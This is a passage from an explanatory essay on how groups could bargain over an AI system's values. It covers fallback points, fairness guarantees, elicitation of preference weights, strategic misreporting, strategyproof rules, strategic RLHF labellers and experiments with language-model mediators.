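| Heritage and local autonomy | 50.5 | 51.25 |
| Animal protection and heritage | 80 | 55 |
| Animal protection and local autonomy | 75 | 65 |
| All three | 70 | 80 |

Pairing heritage with local autonomy achieves almost nothing, because B cares more than A about both, by a similar ratio. The best the groups can do is a small exchange, such as A giving up its half of heritage for another 27.5 percent of local autonomy. In the rows below the one for this pair, the groups swap their whole halves.

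The table also shows that A would like to keep local autonomy off the agenda. That would give A 80 points, ten more than it gets from the full trade, while B would lose 25 and end up with 55. The agreement would still be efficient, so B could object only to who set the agenda.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found the same effect with moral theories. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly torn between a utilitarian theory, which slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk, and common-sense morality, which strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. If she settles the choices separately, under the Nash formula she tosses a coin for each, and her expected score is 0 under both theories,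 on a scale from −10 to 10. If she settles them together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 under both.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against bargaining, since the result depends on how much is included in one decision, and any limit short of a whole life's choices looks arbitrary. Newberry and Ord face the same dilemma. A parliament that takes narrow decisions can end up with a series of choices that every theory ranks below another available series, while a single decision about everything is too complex to work out. Even if each issue has only two options, 30 issues give more than a billion packages. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a decision should cover whatever the agent can decide now, and that Jenny can easily make both choices at once. By that standard, a developer writing one document of values for a model could treat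 everything in the document as one decision, but could not include issues that nobody has thought of yet.

### Fairness over many decisions

In a package deal, a party may lose completely on some issues, so fairness has to be judged across the whole package. Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016), in *Fair Public Decision Making*, point out that the usual test for dividing goods, whether anyone envies another person's share, makes no sense when everyone shares the same outcome. If Alice and Bob eat at an Italian restaurant that only Alice likes, Bob gains nothing by changing seats with her, but letting him choose the film afterwards could make up for it.

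They start from the proportional share. With *n* parties, this is 1/*n* of the score that a party would get by dictating every issue:

Propᵢ = (1/*n*) Σₜ (party *i*'s highest possible score on issue *t*).

The proportional share for A and B is 50 points each. If each issue must be decided entirely one way, no procedure can guarantee this share, because when two parties disagree on a single issue, one of them gets nothing. Conitzer and colleagues therefore propose weaker guarantees, two of which appear in the table with the proportional share.

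| Guarantee | What the party can count on | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional share | 1/*n* of its score as dictator | 50 | 50 |
| Round robin share | Its score if the parties take turns deciding an issue, it goes last, and the others take the issues it values most | 20 | 30 |
| Pessimistic proportional share | Its way on 1/*n* of the issues, rounded down, and only those it values least | 10 | 20 |

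Another of their guarantees, proportionality up to one issue, requires that each party would reach its proportional share if it could change the result on a single issue. This is very weak with three issues. An outcome of 100 for A and 0 for B passes, because switching the result on local autonomy would lift B to 50. The guarantee is stronger when there are hundreds of issues and no single one matters much.

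Taking turns always satisfies the last three guarantees, but it can miss good compromises. Suppose each of two issues has an extreme option worth 1 to one party and 0 to the other, and a compromise worth 2/3 to both. The parties get 1 each if they take turns, but would get 4/3 each if they compromised on both issues.

The proportional share also assumes that no result is worse than zero. If a party scores getting everything it wants as 0 and counts any departure from that as a harm, its proportional share is also 0, which it can reach only by winning everything. Disputes over an AI's values could easily involve such parties. *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2021) proposes a benchmark called general fair share that allows for negative values, and proves that a version of taking turns always comes within one item of it. The proportional share also depends on how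 the parties are listed. If B becomes two parties, A's share drops from 50 points to 33.

### Four candidate fallbacks

To see how much the fallback matters, suppose present arrangements go only 10 percent of A's way on animal protection and halfway on the other issues. The table compares this status quo with three other fallbacks. For each fallback, it gives the efficient agreements each group would like best among those the other would accept.

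| Fallback | Without agreement (A / B) | Best for A (A / B) | Best for B (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 22 / 58 | 79 / 58 | 22 / 94 |
| Equal split | 50 / 50 | 82 / 50 | 50 / 86 |
| Random dictator, equal groups | 50 / 50 | 82 / 50 | 50 / 86 |
| Contest that A wins four times in five | 80 / 20 | 93 / 20 | 80 / 55 |

As a fallback, the status quo favours whoever is already satisfied, which here is B. It is easy to observe today but hard to define for an AI that does not exist yet. Without an agreement, developers might build nothing, keep an older model or release a new one with values they chose themselves. Only the first two would roughly preserve the status quo.

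A random dictatorship, in which each party's chance of winning equals its weight, favours large groups over small ones but ignores wealth and political power. It is the easiest of the four to define in advance because it requires only the list of parties, their weights and what each would do with full control. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the lottery has no definite value for the other parties if several options tie as the winner's favourite. The animals' delegate was such a party, so the example had to assume coin tosses.

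An equal split gives the same expected scores as the lottery in this example, but it favours small groups if every party gets the same share. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a version for moral theories, in which each theory is allotted a share of the decision-maker's resources in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. In their example, the donor torn over procreation would give half to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, and the gifts would cancel out. Giving everything to malaria nets is better according to both theories, so the donor does that instead.

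This works for money and could work for computing time that an AI system controls, but not for a rule that a system either follows or breaks. Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example in which a flood threatens giraffes in one mineshaft and canaries in another. There are enough bricks to protect one shaft, but dividing them between the two kills all the animals and scores 0 under both of the theories involved. If that division is the fallback, each theory's delegate would accept saving the giraffes, saving the canaries or leaving the shafts alone, which saves some of each. If the fallback is instead a coin toss between the theories' favourite options, leaving the shafts alone is the only option that is better than the fallback under both theories.

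Tomasik's fallback is each side's chance of winning a contest for control, based on its money, political support, technology and potential for growth. This favours the powerful and gives children, animals and future people no chance of their own. In Tomasik's example of deep ecologists and animal welfarists, ecologists with an 80 percent chance of winning end up with about 88 points and the welfarists with 34. At even odds, the same calculation gives the ecologists about 63 and the welfarists about 61. A movement that expects to grow may also refuse an early deal, as start-up founders may refuse to sell. Tomasik cites the discount site Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that two years later.

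For an AI that nobody has built, these odds are forecasts, and the parties may disagree about them. If A thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning and B thinks it has a 60 percent chance, A wants at least 80 points and B at least 60. No agreement can satisfy both, since B can get at most 55 points when A gets 80. Still, the parties may really face a contest if talks fail. A lottery based on population is fairer, but a group that expects to win the contest has no self-interested reason to accept the lottery.

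Giving a party more weight does not protect it from a bad fallback. Suppose one theory has 99 percent credence and its rival has 1 percent. The first theory loses 1 point if the rival gets its way, and a further 1,000 if there is no agreement. The rival gains 1 point if it gets its way, and does no worse without an agreement than if the first theory gets its way. A condition derived by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt implies that the Nash formula then gives the whole decision to the rival. Parties may also try to worsen each other's fallbacks by making threats.

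Some fallbacks depend on proposals that nobody wants. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider using each party's worst available outcome as the fallback. In their example, a grant-maker receives an application to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals. No one would fund it, but it lowers the worst outcome for a moral theory on which rats matter, and so weakens that theory's bargaining position. Leaving out options that are worse for some parties and better for none avoids this.

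### What a reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer of such an agreement should ask for a list of the parties, their weights and the names of those who spoke for anyone absent. The reviewer should also check whether the result changes when one party is split in two, or when people are grouped by region instead of belief. The list of issues should include any proposed issues that the organisers left out, with the reasons, because a party can gain from an omission, as A could have gained 10 points from leaving out local autonomy.

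The reviewer should also ask for the result under other fallbacks. The package worth 70 to A and 80 to B is better for both groups than the status quo or the lottery, but A would refuse it if the fallback were a contest that A expected to win four times in five. Both groups would accept an agreement worth 80 and 55 over the contest, but B would refuse it if the fallback were the status quo. No agreement is acceptable to both groups under all three fallbacks, since none gives A at least 80 and B at least 58. A developer who reports only one fallback may therefore present as a compromise an agreement that one side would have had good reason to reject.

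## Measuring how strongly people care

The trade that gives A 70 points and B 80 depends on knowing that A puts 70 points on animal protection and B only 20. Nobody can observe these weights directly, so someone has to ask the groups for them. Because the answers affect what each group gets, each has a reason to misstate its weights.

### Points, packages and interviews

The most direct method is to give people 100 points to divide among the issues, as A and B did. Because the total is fixed, nobody can call everything vital. Much of the evidence on how people find this task comes from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Respondents in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023) tried both ranking projects and cumulative voting, which lets people spread points over them. They rated cumulative voting 7.63 out of 10 for how well it expressed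 their preferences, and ranking 6.06. Participants in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (2023) found dividing points easy but rather slow, and thought that approving a fixed number of projects captured their preferences better. But a list of approved projects doesn't show how much each one matters to the voter, so a method can feel expressive and still omit information needed for bargaining.

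Choices between packages can reveal people's weights without asking them for numbers. Suppose B can have its way on all of heritage or on part of local autonomy. B will take heritage unless the offer on local autonomy exceeds 60 percent, because heritage is worth 30 points to B and 60 percent of local autonomy's 50 points is also 30. By the same reasoning, the tipping point for animal protection is 40 percent of local autonomy. The weights for animal protection, heritage and local autonomy are therefore in the ratio 40 to 60 to 100, which gives 20, 30 and 50 points. Each choice can halve the range in which a tipping point lies, so five choices locate it to within about 3 percentage points. Thirty issues would take 29 tipping points and about 145 choices. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) describes a general trade-off in which simpler formats take less effort but capture preferences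 in less detail.

A language model could interview people, explaining what a setting would change in practice, choosing each pair of packages based on their earlier answers, and reading the estimated weights back for correction. That would suit people who don't naturally express their priorities as points. But the model's wording might nudge people towards certain answers, and if one model interviewed everybody, these biases would all push the same way instead of averaging out. Interviewing a sample again with a different model or a human interviewer would be one way to check for this. People may also be more open with a confidential intermediary than with an opponent, but they could still exaggerate, as they could on a form.

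### Votes that run out

Researchers can also infer how strongly people care from how they use a limited supply of votes. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An experimental study of storable votes*, studied committees that take a series of yes-or-no decisions. Each member has a fixed number of votes and can save them for the decisions that matter most to them. The subjects did not find the best strategy, which is hard to calculate, but they did cast more votes when they cared more. Casella and colleagues report that this was enough to bring efficiency very close to what the theory predicted for perfect play.

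Quadratic voting makes it expensive to concentrate votes. Casting *v* votes on an issue costs *v*² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Suppose every extra vote has the same small chance of changing the result on any issue. The benefit of another vote is then proportional to the issue's weight, while its cost is roughly 2*v*. Voters do best when weight divided by votes is the same for every issue, which means voting in proportion to their weights. If votes had a constant price, A would do best to spend everything on animal protection and B to spend everything on local autonomy, and nobody would vote on heritage. With 100 credits each and proportional voting, the groups would vote like this:

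| Issue | A's votes (cost) | B's votes (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Animal protection | 9.5 (91) | 3.2 (11) |
| Heritage | 1.4 (2) | 4.9 (24) |
| Local autonomy | 2.7 (7) | 8.1 (66) |

If the side with more votes wins the whole issue, the result is the traded package, worth 70 and 80. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) reports a theorem by Lalley and Weyl that only the quadratic formula, among pricing rules of its kind, maximizes total welfare, provided voters agree on the chance that an extra vote will be decisive. That condition may roughly hold in a large electorate, but it fails for two groups that know each other's weights. If A foresaw B's votes, it could spend 11 credits on animal protection and 67 on local autonomy, win both, and leave B with 30 points.

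Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested both voting methods on real political questions. They asked 647 Californians to vote on four ballot propositions, about bilingual education, immigration enforcement, teachers' tenure and public borrowing, and to divide 100 points among the propositions by importance. About half then received one bonus vote to add to any proposition. The others used a simplified quadratic scheme that let them cast four votes of weight 1, three of 1.2, two of 1.5 or one of 2. To give the votes real consequences, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation supporting any proposition that passed.

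Both methods gave the same four results as majority voting. To see what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new samples from each set of respondents. They measured surplus, the improvement in total points over tossing a coin, as a share of the largest improvement possible.

| Sample | Majority voting | Alternative method |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus vote | 71% | 85% |
| Quadratic scheme | 94% | 98% |

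These figures average over several assumptions about how people use their votes, and the differences are not statistically significant. When the simulations used the votes people actually cast, the bonus vote recovered 29 percent of the surplus that majority voting missed, and the quadratic scheme recovered 64 percent. But when a minority won something, total welfare was lower than under majority voting in 28 percent of simulated elections with the bonus vote and 36 percent with the quadratic scheme. *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008), an earlier study of a single bonus vote, found better results when the minority felt especially strongly. The minority then had a 15 to 30 percent chance of winning at least one contest, and when it did, total welfare had an 85 to 95 percent chance of rising.

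### How B gains by exaggerating

So far A and B have reported their weights honestly. Suppose an organiser collects the weights and picks the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks (the Nash bargaining solution). With a fallback of 50 each, honest reports lead to 70 and 80.

Now let B report 60, 15 and 25 in place of 20, 30 and 50. B seems to care a great deal about animal protection, so conceding it looks like a large sacrifice that A should pay for. If A gets a share *x* of its way on animal protection and B gets the other two issues, the organiser maximizes

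(70*x* − 50)(50 − 60*x*),

and the answer is *x* = 65/84, or about 77 percent. A falls from 70 points to about 54. By its true weights, B rises from 80 to about 84.5. B gains less than 5 points and A loses almost 16, because the lie hands B a piece of animal protection that B hardly wants.

A can do the same. If A reports 50, 20 and 30 while B is honest, A gets animal protection and half of heritage. The table shows the true scores for each combination of reports.

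| | B reports honestly | B reports 60, 15, 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A reports honestly | 70 / 80 | 54 / 84.5 |
| A reports 50, 20, 30 | 75 / 65 | 36 / 18 |

When both exaggerate, A appears to care less than B about animals and more about everything else. The organiser therefore arranges the trade backwards, giving A heritage and local autonomy and B most of animal protection. Each group gains according to the values it reported, but actually ends up well below the 50 points it could have had without an agreement.

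Exaggerating is risky even against an honest opponent. If B goes a little further and reports 75, 10 and 15, the trade reverses and B is left with about 14 points. B has to know A's weights fairly well to lie safely. This gives some protection between strangers, but political opponents often know what the other side cares about most.

### What truthful rules give up

A procedure is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Voting separately on each issue is strategyproof, as Wojtowicz and colleagues show in their setting, because voters can't report how much they care.

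Hortala-Vallve (2007) proved in *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions* that when several yes-or-no issues are settled together without payments, a strategyproof rule can respond only to people's relative weights across issues. It can't take account of B caring twice as much as A about the whole agenda, because everyone would claim to care more. Giving each party 100 points therefore loses no information that a strategyproof rule could have used.

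Some strategyproof rules do respond to relative weights. One of Hortala-Vallve's examples works like quadratic voting, except that votes shift the odds on an issue instead of deciding it outright. With two parties who have 100 credits each, A's chance of winning an issue is

½ + (A's votes − B's votes)/40.

Each extra vote is worth the same however the other side votes, so both groups do best by voting honestly, in proportion to their true weights. With the votes in the earlier table, A has a 66 percent chance of winning on animal protection, 41 percent on heritage and 37 percent on local autonomy. The expected scores are about 57 and 56. Both groups do better than under the halfway settlement, but they miss most of the gain from an honest trade.

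The rule can also fail to adopt something everyone wants. If A and B wanted the same thing on heritage and cast 1.4 and 4.9 votes for it, they would get it only 66 percent of the time. Hortala-Vallve shows that no strategyproof rule, however many issues it covers, can both respond to strength of preference and always adopt what everyone wants, unless some preferences can be ruled out beforehand. This defect does no harm if every issue on the agenda is contested, as all three are for A and B. A rule can also avoid the defect if we accept a weaker standard of honesty, under which each party does best by telling the truth if it expects the others to do so.

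### Private information and lost trades

Even that weaker standard can be too much to ask. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one seller with one object and one buyer. Each knows only their own valuation. The two valuations are independent, and each could fall anywhere in a range that overlaps with the other's. The theorem is that no bargaining procedure can satisfy all of the following conditions without an outside subsidy:

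- each side does best by reporting honestly if the other does;
- neither side expects to lose by taking part;
- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

A buyer and a seller can miss a trade that would benefit both, because each can improve their price by pretending to be less eager. Suppose both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the two sides name prices at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. In equilibrium, a seller with valuation *s* asks for ⅔*s* + ¼, and a buyer with valuation *b* offers ⅔*b* + 1/12. A seller at 0.4 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer at 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they fail to trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have suited both.

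Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no procedure produces larger expected gains in this example. Trade happens only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter, which excludes 44 percent of the worthwhile trades. The excluded trades are the least valuable ones, so the parties still obtain about 84 percent of the possible gains. An outsider who wanted every worthwhile trade to go ahead would have to pay the parties, on average, an amount equal to the total gains from trade.

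The theorem does not apply directly to A and B, because they exchange concessions rather than money. But like the buyer and the seller, each has a motive to look reluctant to give up what the other wants. Adding issues doesn't automatically help. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) extended the analysis to two different assets, still with payments. If one side starts with both assets, fully efficient trade is possible when the assets are substitutes (worth less together than separately) and impossible when they are complements (worth more together). The reverse is true if each side starts with one asset. Initial ownership in their model corresponds to the fallback for A and B, so the choice of fallback may affect whether the parties can find a good agreement as well as who gains from it.

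### Many decisions and a fixed budget of strong claims

It is easier to measure how strongly people care when the same parties face many similar decisions. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) begins with two people who choose between two options. Each person prefers one option either weakly (worth 1) or strongly (worth 2), and all four combinations of option and strength are equally likely. If they make only one decision, and claiming a strong preference would break a tie, both will always claim one. The best they can do is vote and toss a coin when they disagree, and in a quarter of their disagreements the coin favours the person who cares less.

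The remedy is to settle *K* such decisions together and limit how often each person can make each claim. Each person must report a strong preference for the first option on exactly a quarter of the decisions, a weak preference for it on another quarter, and so on. The organiser then treats the reports as true and applies the rule that everyone would have wanted if honesty were guaranteed. Anyone who claims a strong preference on a minor decision has one fewer strong claim to make on a major one, so people have a reason to report strong preferences where they really have them. They have to misreport a little when their real preferences do not fit the quotas.

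Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of decisions, *K*, grows, every equilibrium gives people close to what they would get if everyone were honest. A party that reports as truthfully as the quotas allow secures nearly this much whatever the others do, and groups of parties gain almost nothing by colluding. The procedure needs no money and no comparison of one person's satisfaction with another's. It can also let any party reject the whole package at the end, but not individual parts of it. The shortfall from full efficiency is of the order of 1/√*K*, which is a tenth for 100 decisions and a hundredth for 10,000. A correction by Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) loosened a bound in the paper's definition of approximate truthfulness but did not change the main result.

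The theorem has demanding assumptions. The decisions must be independent copies of one another, each party's preferences must be independent of the others', and the value of a package must be the sum of the values of its parts. The organiser must also know how often each party feels strongly, because the quotas are based on those frequencies. No party can have good reason to expect stronger opposition on one decision than on another.

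A and B do not meet most of these conditions. Suppose an organiser makes each group assign the weights 50, 30 and 20 to the three issues in any order. If both rank the issues honestly, the Nash solution gives A 75 points and B 65. But A knows that B cares most about local autonomy. If A assigns 50 to local autonomy and 30 to animal protection, it gets all of animal protection and half of local autonomy, and the true scores become 80 for A and 55 for B. Rationing the weights therefore limits exaggeration but does not prevent it when there are only three issues and a group knows its opponent's priorities.

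A deployed AI model makes a vast number of decisions, so the approach is more promising for routine conduct than for a handful of principles. Each party could mark a fixed share of a large set of test cases as vital. The cases would not be independent, since someone who feels strongly about battery hens probably feels strongly about pigs. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) reports that Ball and Kattwinkel have relaxed the conditions by bounding the errors that arise when the decisions are few or the quotas are wrong. It also considers a related problem, in which a principal leaves decisions to a better-informed agent, and warns that linking the decisions brings no guaranteed benefit if the principal knows nothing about how their circumstances are related.

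### Strategic labellers in AI training

The people who supply training feedback have the same incentives as A and B. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied methods that learn from labellers with different values, each of whom may misreport them to steer the model. Under one existing method, a single strategic labeller can, in the worst case, reduce total welfare from near its maximum to almost nothing. In their example, a labeller who disagrees strongly with everyone else pretends to care about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody. The method treats these false reports as sincere, which gives the labeller a large influence over the finished model.

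Making the method strategyproof limits the welfare it can guarantee here too. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best achievable welfare, which is 1 percent for 100 labellers. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed labeller or choose between two fixed options.

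They propose a compromise that is approximately strategyproof. The algorithm estimates each labeller's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and allows cautiously for errors in the estimates. A median barely moves when one person exaggerates. Under further assumptions about the range of behaviour open to the model and the coverage of the data, the incentive to lie shrinks as each labeller answers more questions, and the model approaches the welfare-maximizing one as the numbers of labellers and answers grow. But with 51 labellers from A and 49 from B, every median weight is A's, so the result matches a majority vote on each issue.

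Other researchers propose paying labellers in ways that reward honesty, though Kleine Buening and colleagues consider this often impractical. Cai and colleagues list several more studies from 2025 on truthful reporting and on how to weight labellers, and treat the design of such incentives as part of alignment. The theorems establish what a determined labeller could achieve by misreporting, but how often labellers try this is an empirical question. Paid annotators with no stake in the model's values have less reason to try than campaigners invited to represent a cause.

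### Weights that shift

Honest people may also give unreliable answers. Few have considered how much an AI system should do for heritage compared with local autonomy, and someone without a settled view may form one only when asked, influenced by the wording or the previous question. A stated weight of 30 is then more precise than the underlying preference.

In the Californian survey, 74 percent of respondents with a bonus vote used it on the proposition to which they had given the most points. In the quadratic scheme, 40 percent chose the single heavy vote, although their stated points implied that only 24 percent should. On immigration, supporters of the proposition had assigned most of the high scores, but opponents cast most of the bonus votes. Casella and Sanchez note that few people were responsible for that reversal and that it may be noise. Some of the other mismatches could be tactical,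 since a bonus vote is worth more in a close contest. Even so, the two measures, taken in one sitting, disagreed often enough that a single set of stated weights looks like a rough estimate.

For A and B, rough estimates are enough to show that a trade is worthwhile. The traded package is better for A than meeting halfway if A's weight on animal protection is above 50, and better for B if B's is below 50. A's figure could be off by 19 points and B's by 29 without changing this conclusion.

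How the groups divide the gains is more sensitive. Suppose A had reported 55, 20 and 25 on another day. The Nash solution would then give A 37.5 percent of heritage as well as animal protection, and B's score would fall from 80 to about 69. If the change reflects only A's mood, B loses 11 points for no good reason. Averaging over a group's many members removes random fluctuations, but not a shift that affects them all, such as one caused by a week of news about slaughterhouses. An organiser can guard against this by collecting the weights on different dates and by different methods, and by proposing packages that leave both groups better off under every set of weights.

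## Finding the trades

Anyone who can see both sets of weights can find the package worth 70 to A and 80 to B by comparing ratios. Negotiators normally know only their own weights, and experiments since the 1970s show that they often settle for less than they could have had. Almost all of these experiments use money, goods or points, so they test whether people can find a trade, not whether they will make one when their moral values are at stake.

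### What people miss

In the standard experiment, two people negotiate over several issues, and each has a private table showing how many points every option is worth to them. *Playing it safe*, by Schauer, Majer and colleagues, gives an example with two issues and three options for each. One player gets 40 points for their favourite option on the first issue and 24 for the middle one. On the second issue, which matters less to them, they get 12 points for the middle option and 4 for the worst. The other player wants the opposite on both issues and cares more about the second. If they choose the middle option on both issues, each gets 24 + 12 = 36. If each gives way on the issue they care less about, each gets 40 + 4 = 44.

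Researchers usually measure joint gain by adding the two players' scores, which here rise from 72 to 88. This is less of a problem in a laboratory than among real groups, because the experimenter decides what a point is worth to each side. But the sum doesn't measure how the players divide the points, so it also helps to check whether another agreement would have been better for both.

Schauer and colleagues recorded the conversations in one of their experiments. One pair discussed a single issue on which one player wanted option E and the other option B, and they gradually moved towards C. In another pair, a player said option E on one issue was essential, and the partner offered it in return for option A on a different issue. The partner could make that offer only after learning what mattered most to the other player. Dean Pruitt and Steven Lewis studied such exchanges in 1975. *LLM Information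 Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) summarises the finding that sharing information can raise joint gains, while tactics aimed only at a bigger share tend to lower them.

Thompson (1991), in *Information exchange in negotiation*, found that joint gains rose even when only one member of a pair gave or asked for information, and that those who gave it did no worse than their opponents. A could therefore open by telling B that animal protection is its top priority. This reveals much less than a full set of weights, so Thompson's finding is compatible with B gaining by exaggerating its weights to an organiser.

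Many negotiators never look for a trade because they assume there isn't one. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found that most people start out believing that the other side's interests are completely opposed to their own. If A assumes that B's weights are the same as its own, A has no reason to propose a package. In these experiments, people did most of their learning about the other side's interests within the first few minutes, and those who learned earlier earned more.

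Some negotiators miss points on which they agree. Suppose A and B both want the AI system to tell users that it is a machine, but each assumes the other objects. They might settle on partial disclosure, which neither wants. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments that looked for this mistake. According to Yang and Nyarko, the pairs failed to get an outcome they both preferred in about one agreement in five. Agreeing on a shared preference is easier than logrolling, since nobody has to give anything up. Thompson and Hrebec also report that people sometimes settled for the worse outcome after realising they agreed.

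Larger potential gains seem to be easier to find. Hossiep et al. (2020) combined many experiments and found that negotiators realised more of the available joint gain when the task offered more. Groups may also do better than individuals. Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996), in *Team negotiation*, found that joint profit rose when at least one side was a team, because teams exchanged more information and judged the other side's interests more accurately. Teams of friends did worse than teams of non-friends. If that result carries over, A might choose delegates who aren't all friends.

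Negotiations over an AI's values would differ from these experiments in at least two ways. First, nobody knows exactly what a given rule would do for animals or for heritage. Schauer and colleagues reviewed 581 experiments on integrative bargaining, screened thousands of other articles, and found only four studies of how uncertain outcomes affect logrolling. In their own three experiments, with 502 people, negotiators traded less well when outcomes were uncertain and tended towards compromises, even when no trade could have reduced the uncertainty.

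The second difference is who takes part. In *Negotiation Strategy*, Brett, Ramirez-Marin and Galoni combined studies from Western and Asian countries and found that the usual measures of negotiation strategy predicted joint gains only in the Western samples. An organiser who wants agreement among people from many countries can't assume that advice drawn from American laboratories will work for all of them.

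### Reopening a deal that both sides have signed

In 1985 Howard Raiffa proposed a remedy called the post-settlement settlement. The parties first negotiate and sign an agreement. A neutral mediator then talks to each of them in private and looks for an agreement that both would prefer. If both accept the new agreement, it replaces the old one. Otherwise the old one stands. A and B might sign the halfway settlement, worth 50 points each, and then learn from the mediator that they could have 70 and 80.

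Yang and Nyarko use an example to explain why people may be more open after signing. A buyer who urgently needs a web address for a product launch hides the deadline during price negotiations, because the seller could use it to demand more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too. Yang and Nyarko also cite an experiment by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang with a similar pattern. Suppliers in a procurement auction knew which location the buyer preferred. When that location was also the cheapest to supply, 94 percent of winning suppliers recommended it after the auction, but only 42 percent of bidders did so beforehand.

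This reasoning works best when the new terms don't reopen the old dispute, but for A and B they would. With 50 points each as the fallback, A could still end up with anything from 50 to 82 points, so both groups have a reason to fight over the terms and to exaggerate. A signed agreement limits the damage, because either group can refuse a package that would leave it with less than 50. But if the groups expect a mediator to step in later, they may bargain harder over the first agreement, because it sets the fallback for the second.

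Early attempts improved few agreements. Arvind Rangaswamy and Richard Shell built a post-settlement stage into negotiation software in 1997. Of 14 pairs who reached that stage with an inefficient agreement, six reopened it and three improved it. Johannes Gettinger and colleagues studied a larger sample in 2016, using a web-based system called Inspire. Of 163 pairs with an inefficient agreement, 52 entered the post-settlement stage and 21, about one in eight of the 163, reached a better deal.

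Yang and Nyarko, who report both studies, suggest the software's design was partly to blame. The programs calculated new packages from the preferences people had entered before negotiating, but some people's preferences had changed by the end, and Inspire did not let users revise them. To get the improvement, pairs also had to start negotiating again, which participants found unpleasant. Only about half of the pairs that entered Inspire's final stage exchanged two or more messages.

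### A language model between the parties

Yang and Nyarko used a language model as a mediator. In January 2026 they recruited American adults online, and 344 of them negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. The pairs chatted by text and could make binding offers with a price and any other terms they liked. Each participant received $3 and could earn up to $3 more, depending on how good the final agreement was for them. The two sides did not compete for the bonus.

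In the control group, the first agreement was final. In the treatment group, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately for about three minutes each. The model was given the agreement and the chat but not the private instructions describing each role, so beyond those it had only what people chose to tell it. A second instance of the model read both interviews and drafted a new agreement. The buyer and seller then saw both agreements side by side, and each decided privately whether to accept the new one.

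Both sides accepted the new agreement in 65 of the 75 treatment pairs. In nine pairs only one side accepted, and in one pair neither did. Participants then rated five statements from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Control group | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| The agreement is fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| I am satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
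| The other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 |
| The agreement is clear and easy to carry out | 6.17 | 6.21 |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in satisfaction runs from 0.38 to 1.11 points. The 87 percent acceptance rate is also far above any in the earlier studies, in which most pairs never considered a new package. The model asked people about their interests after they had negotiated, wrote the new agreement itself and left them with a single decision.

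However, the model mostly added terms that the negotiators had left out rather than finding trades. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals and fell in the other two. Only 12 of the 75 original agreements contained any term besides the price, and many of those just restated the price or the transfer of ownership. All 75 proposals contained such terms. Seventy covered the closing date and payment, 65 covered how to transfer the domain and who would pay the fees, and 33 included assurances about the domain.

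In *Achieving Integrative Agreements*, Pruitt (1983) distinguishes logrolling from other ways of reaching such agreements, including adding resources and compensating one side with something unrelated. A closing date that suits both buyer and seller resembles the shared interests that Thompson and Hrebec studied, rather than any of these methods. Some proposals may have traded one added term for another, but the experiment did not measure whether any did. For A and B, the model would have to propose that each group give up something it had already won, and few participants in this experiment received such a proposal.

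The experiment also had no scored payoffs. If two people accept a proposal, they probably both prefer it, but nobody can calculate how much they gained or how much more they could have gained. Participants may have accepted extra clauses because a fuller contract looked more likely to earn the bonus. The control group had no interview, so some of the treatment group's extra satisfaction may have come from the attention, or from the advance promise that an AI system would look for "win-win improvements". Yang and Nyarko acknowledge most of these limits and propose a version with scored issues and a comparable interview for the control group. Such an experiment could give pairs the weights of A and B and measure how far a mediator moves them from 50 and 50 towards 70 and 80.

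A mediator can also look for a statement that people will jointly endorse. Yang and Nyarko describe the Habermas Machine, a system that collected the private opinions of people who disagreed and drafted group statements from them. Participants preferred its statements to those of a human mediator, and the groups moved closer to agreement. A shared statement is useful where views overlap, but it does not specify what A should concede on heritage in return for B's concession on animals.

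### Models that bargain for themselves

Language models can also act as negotiators instructed to do well for one side. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, on six negotiation games against an untrained copy of itself. They rewarded the model for its own payoff and for reaching agreement quickly, and gave it no instructions on how to negotiate.

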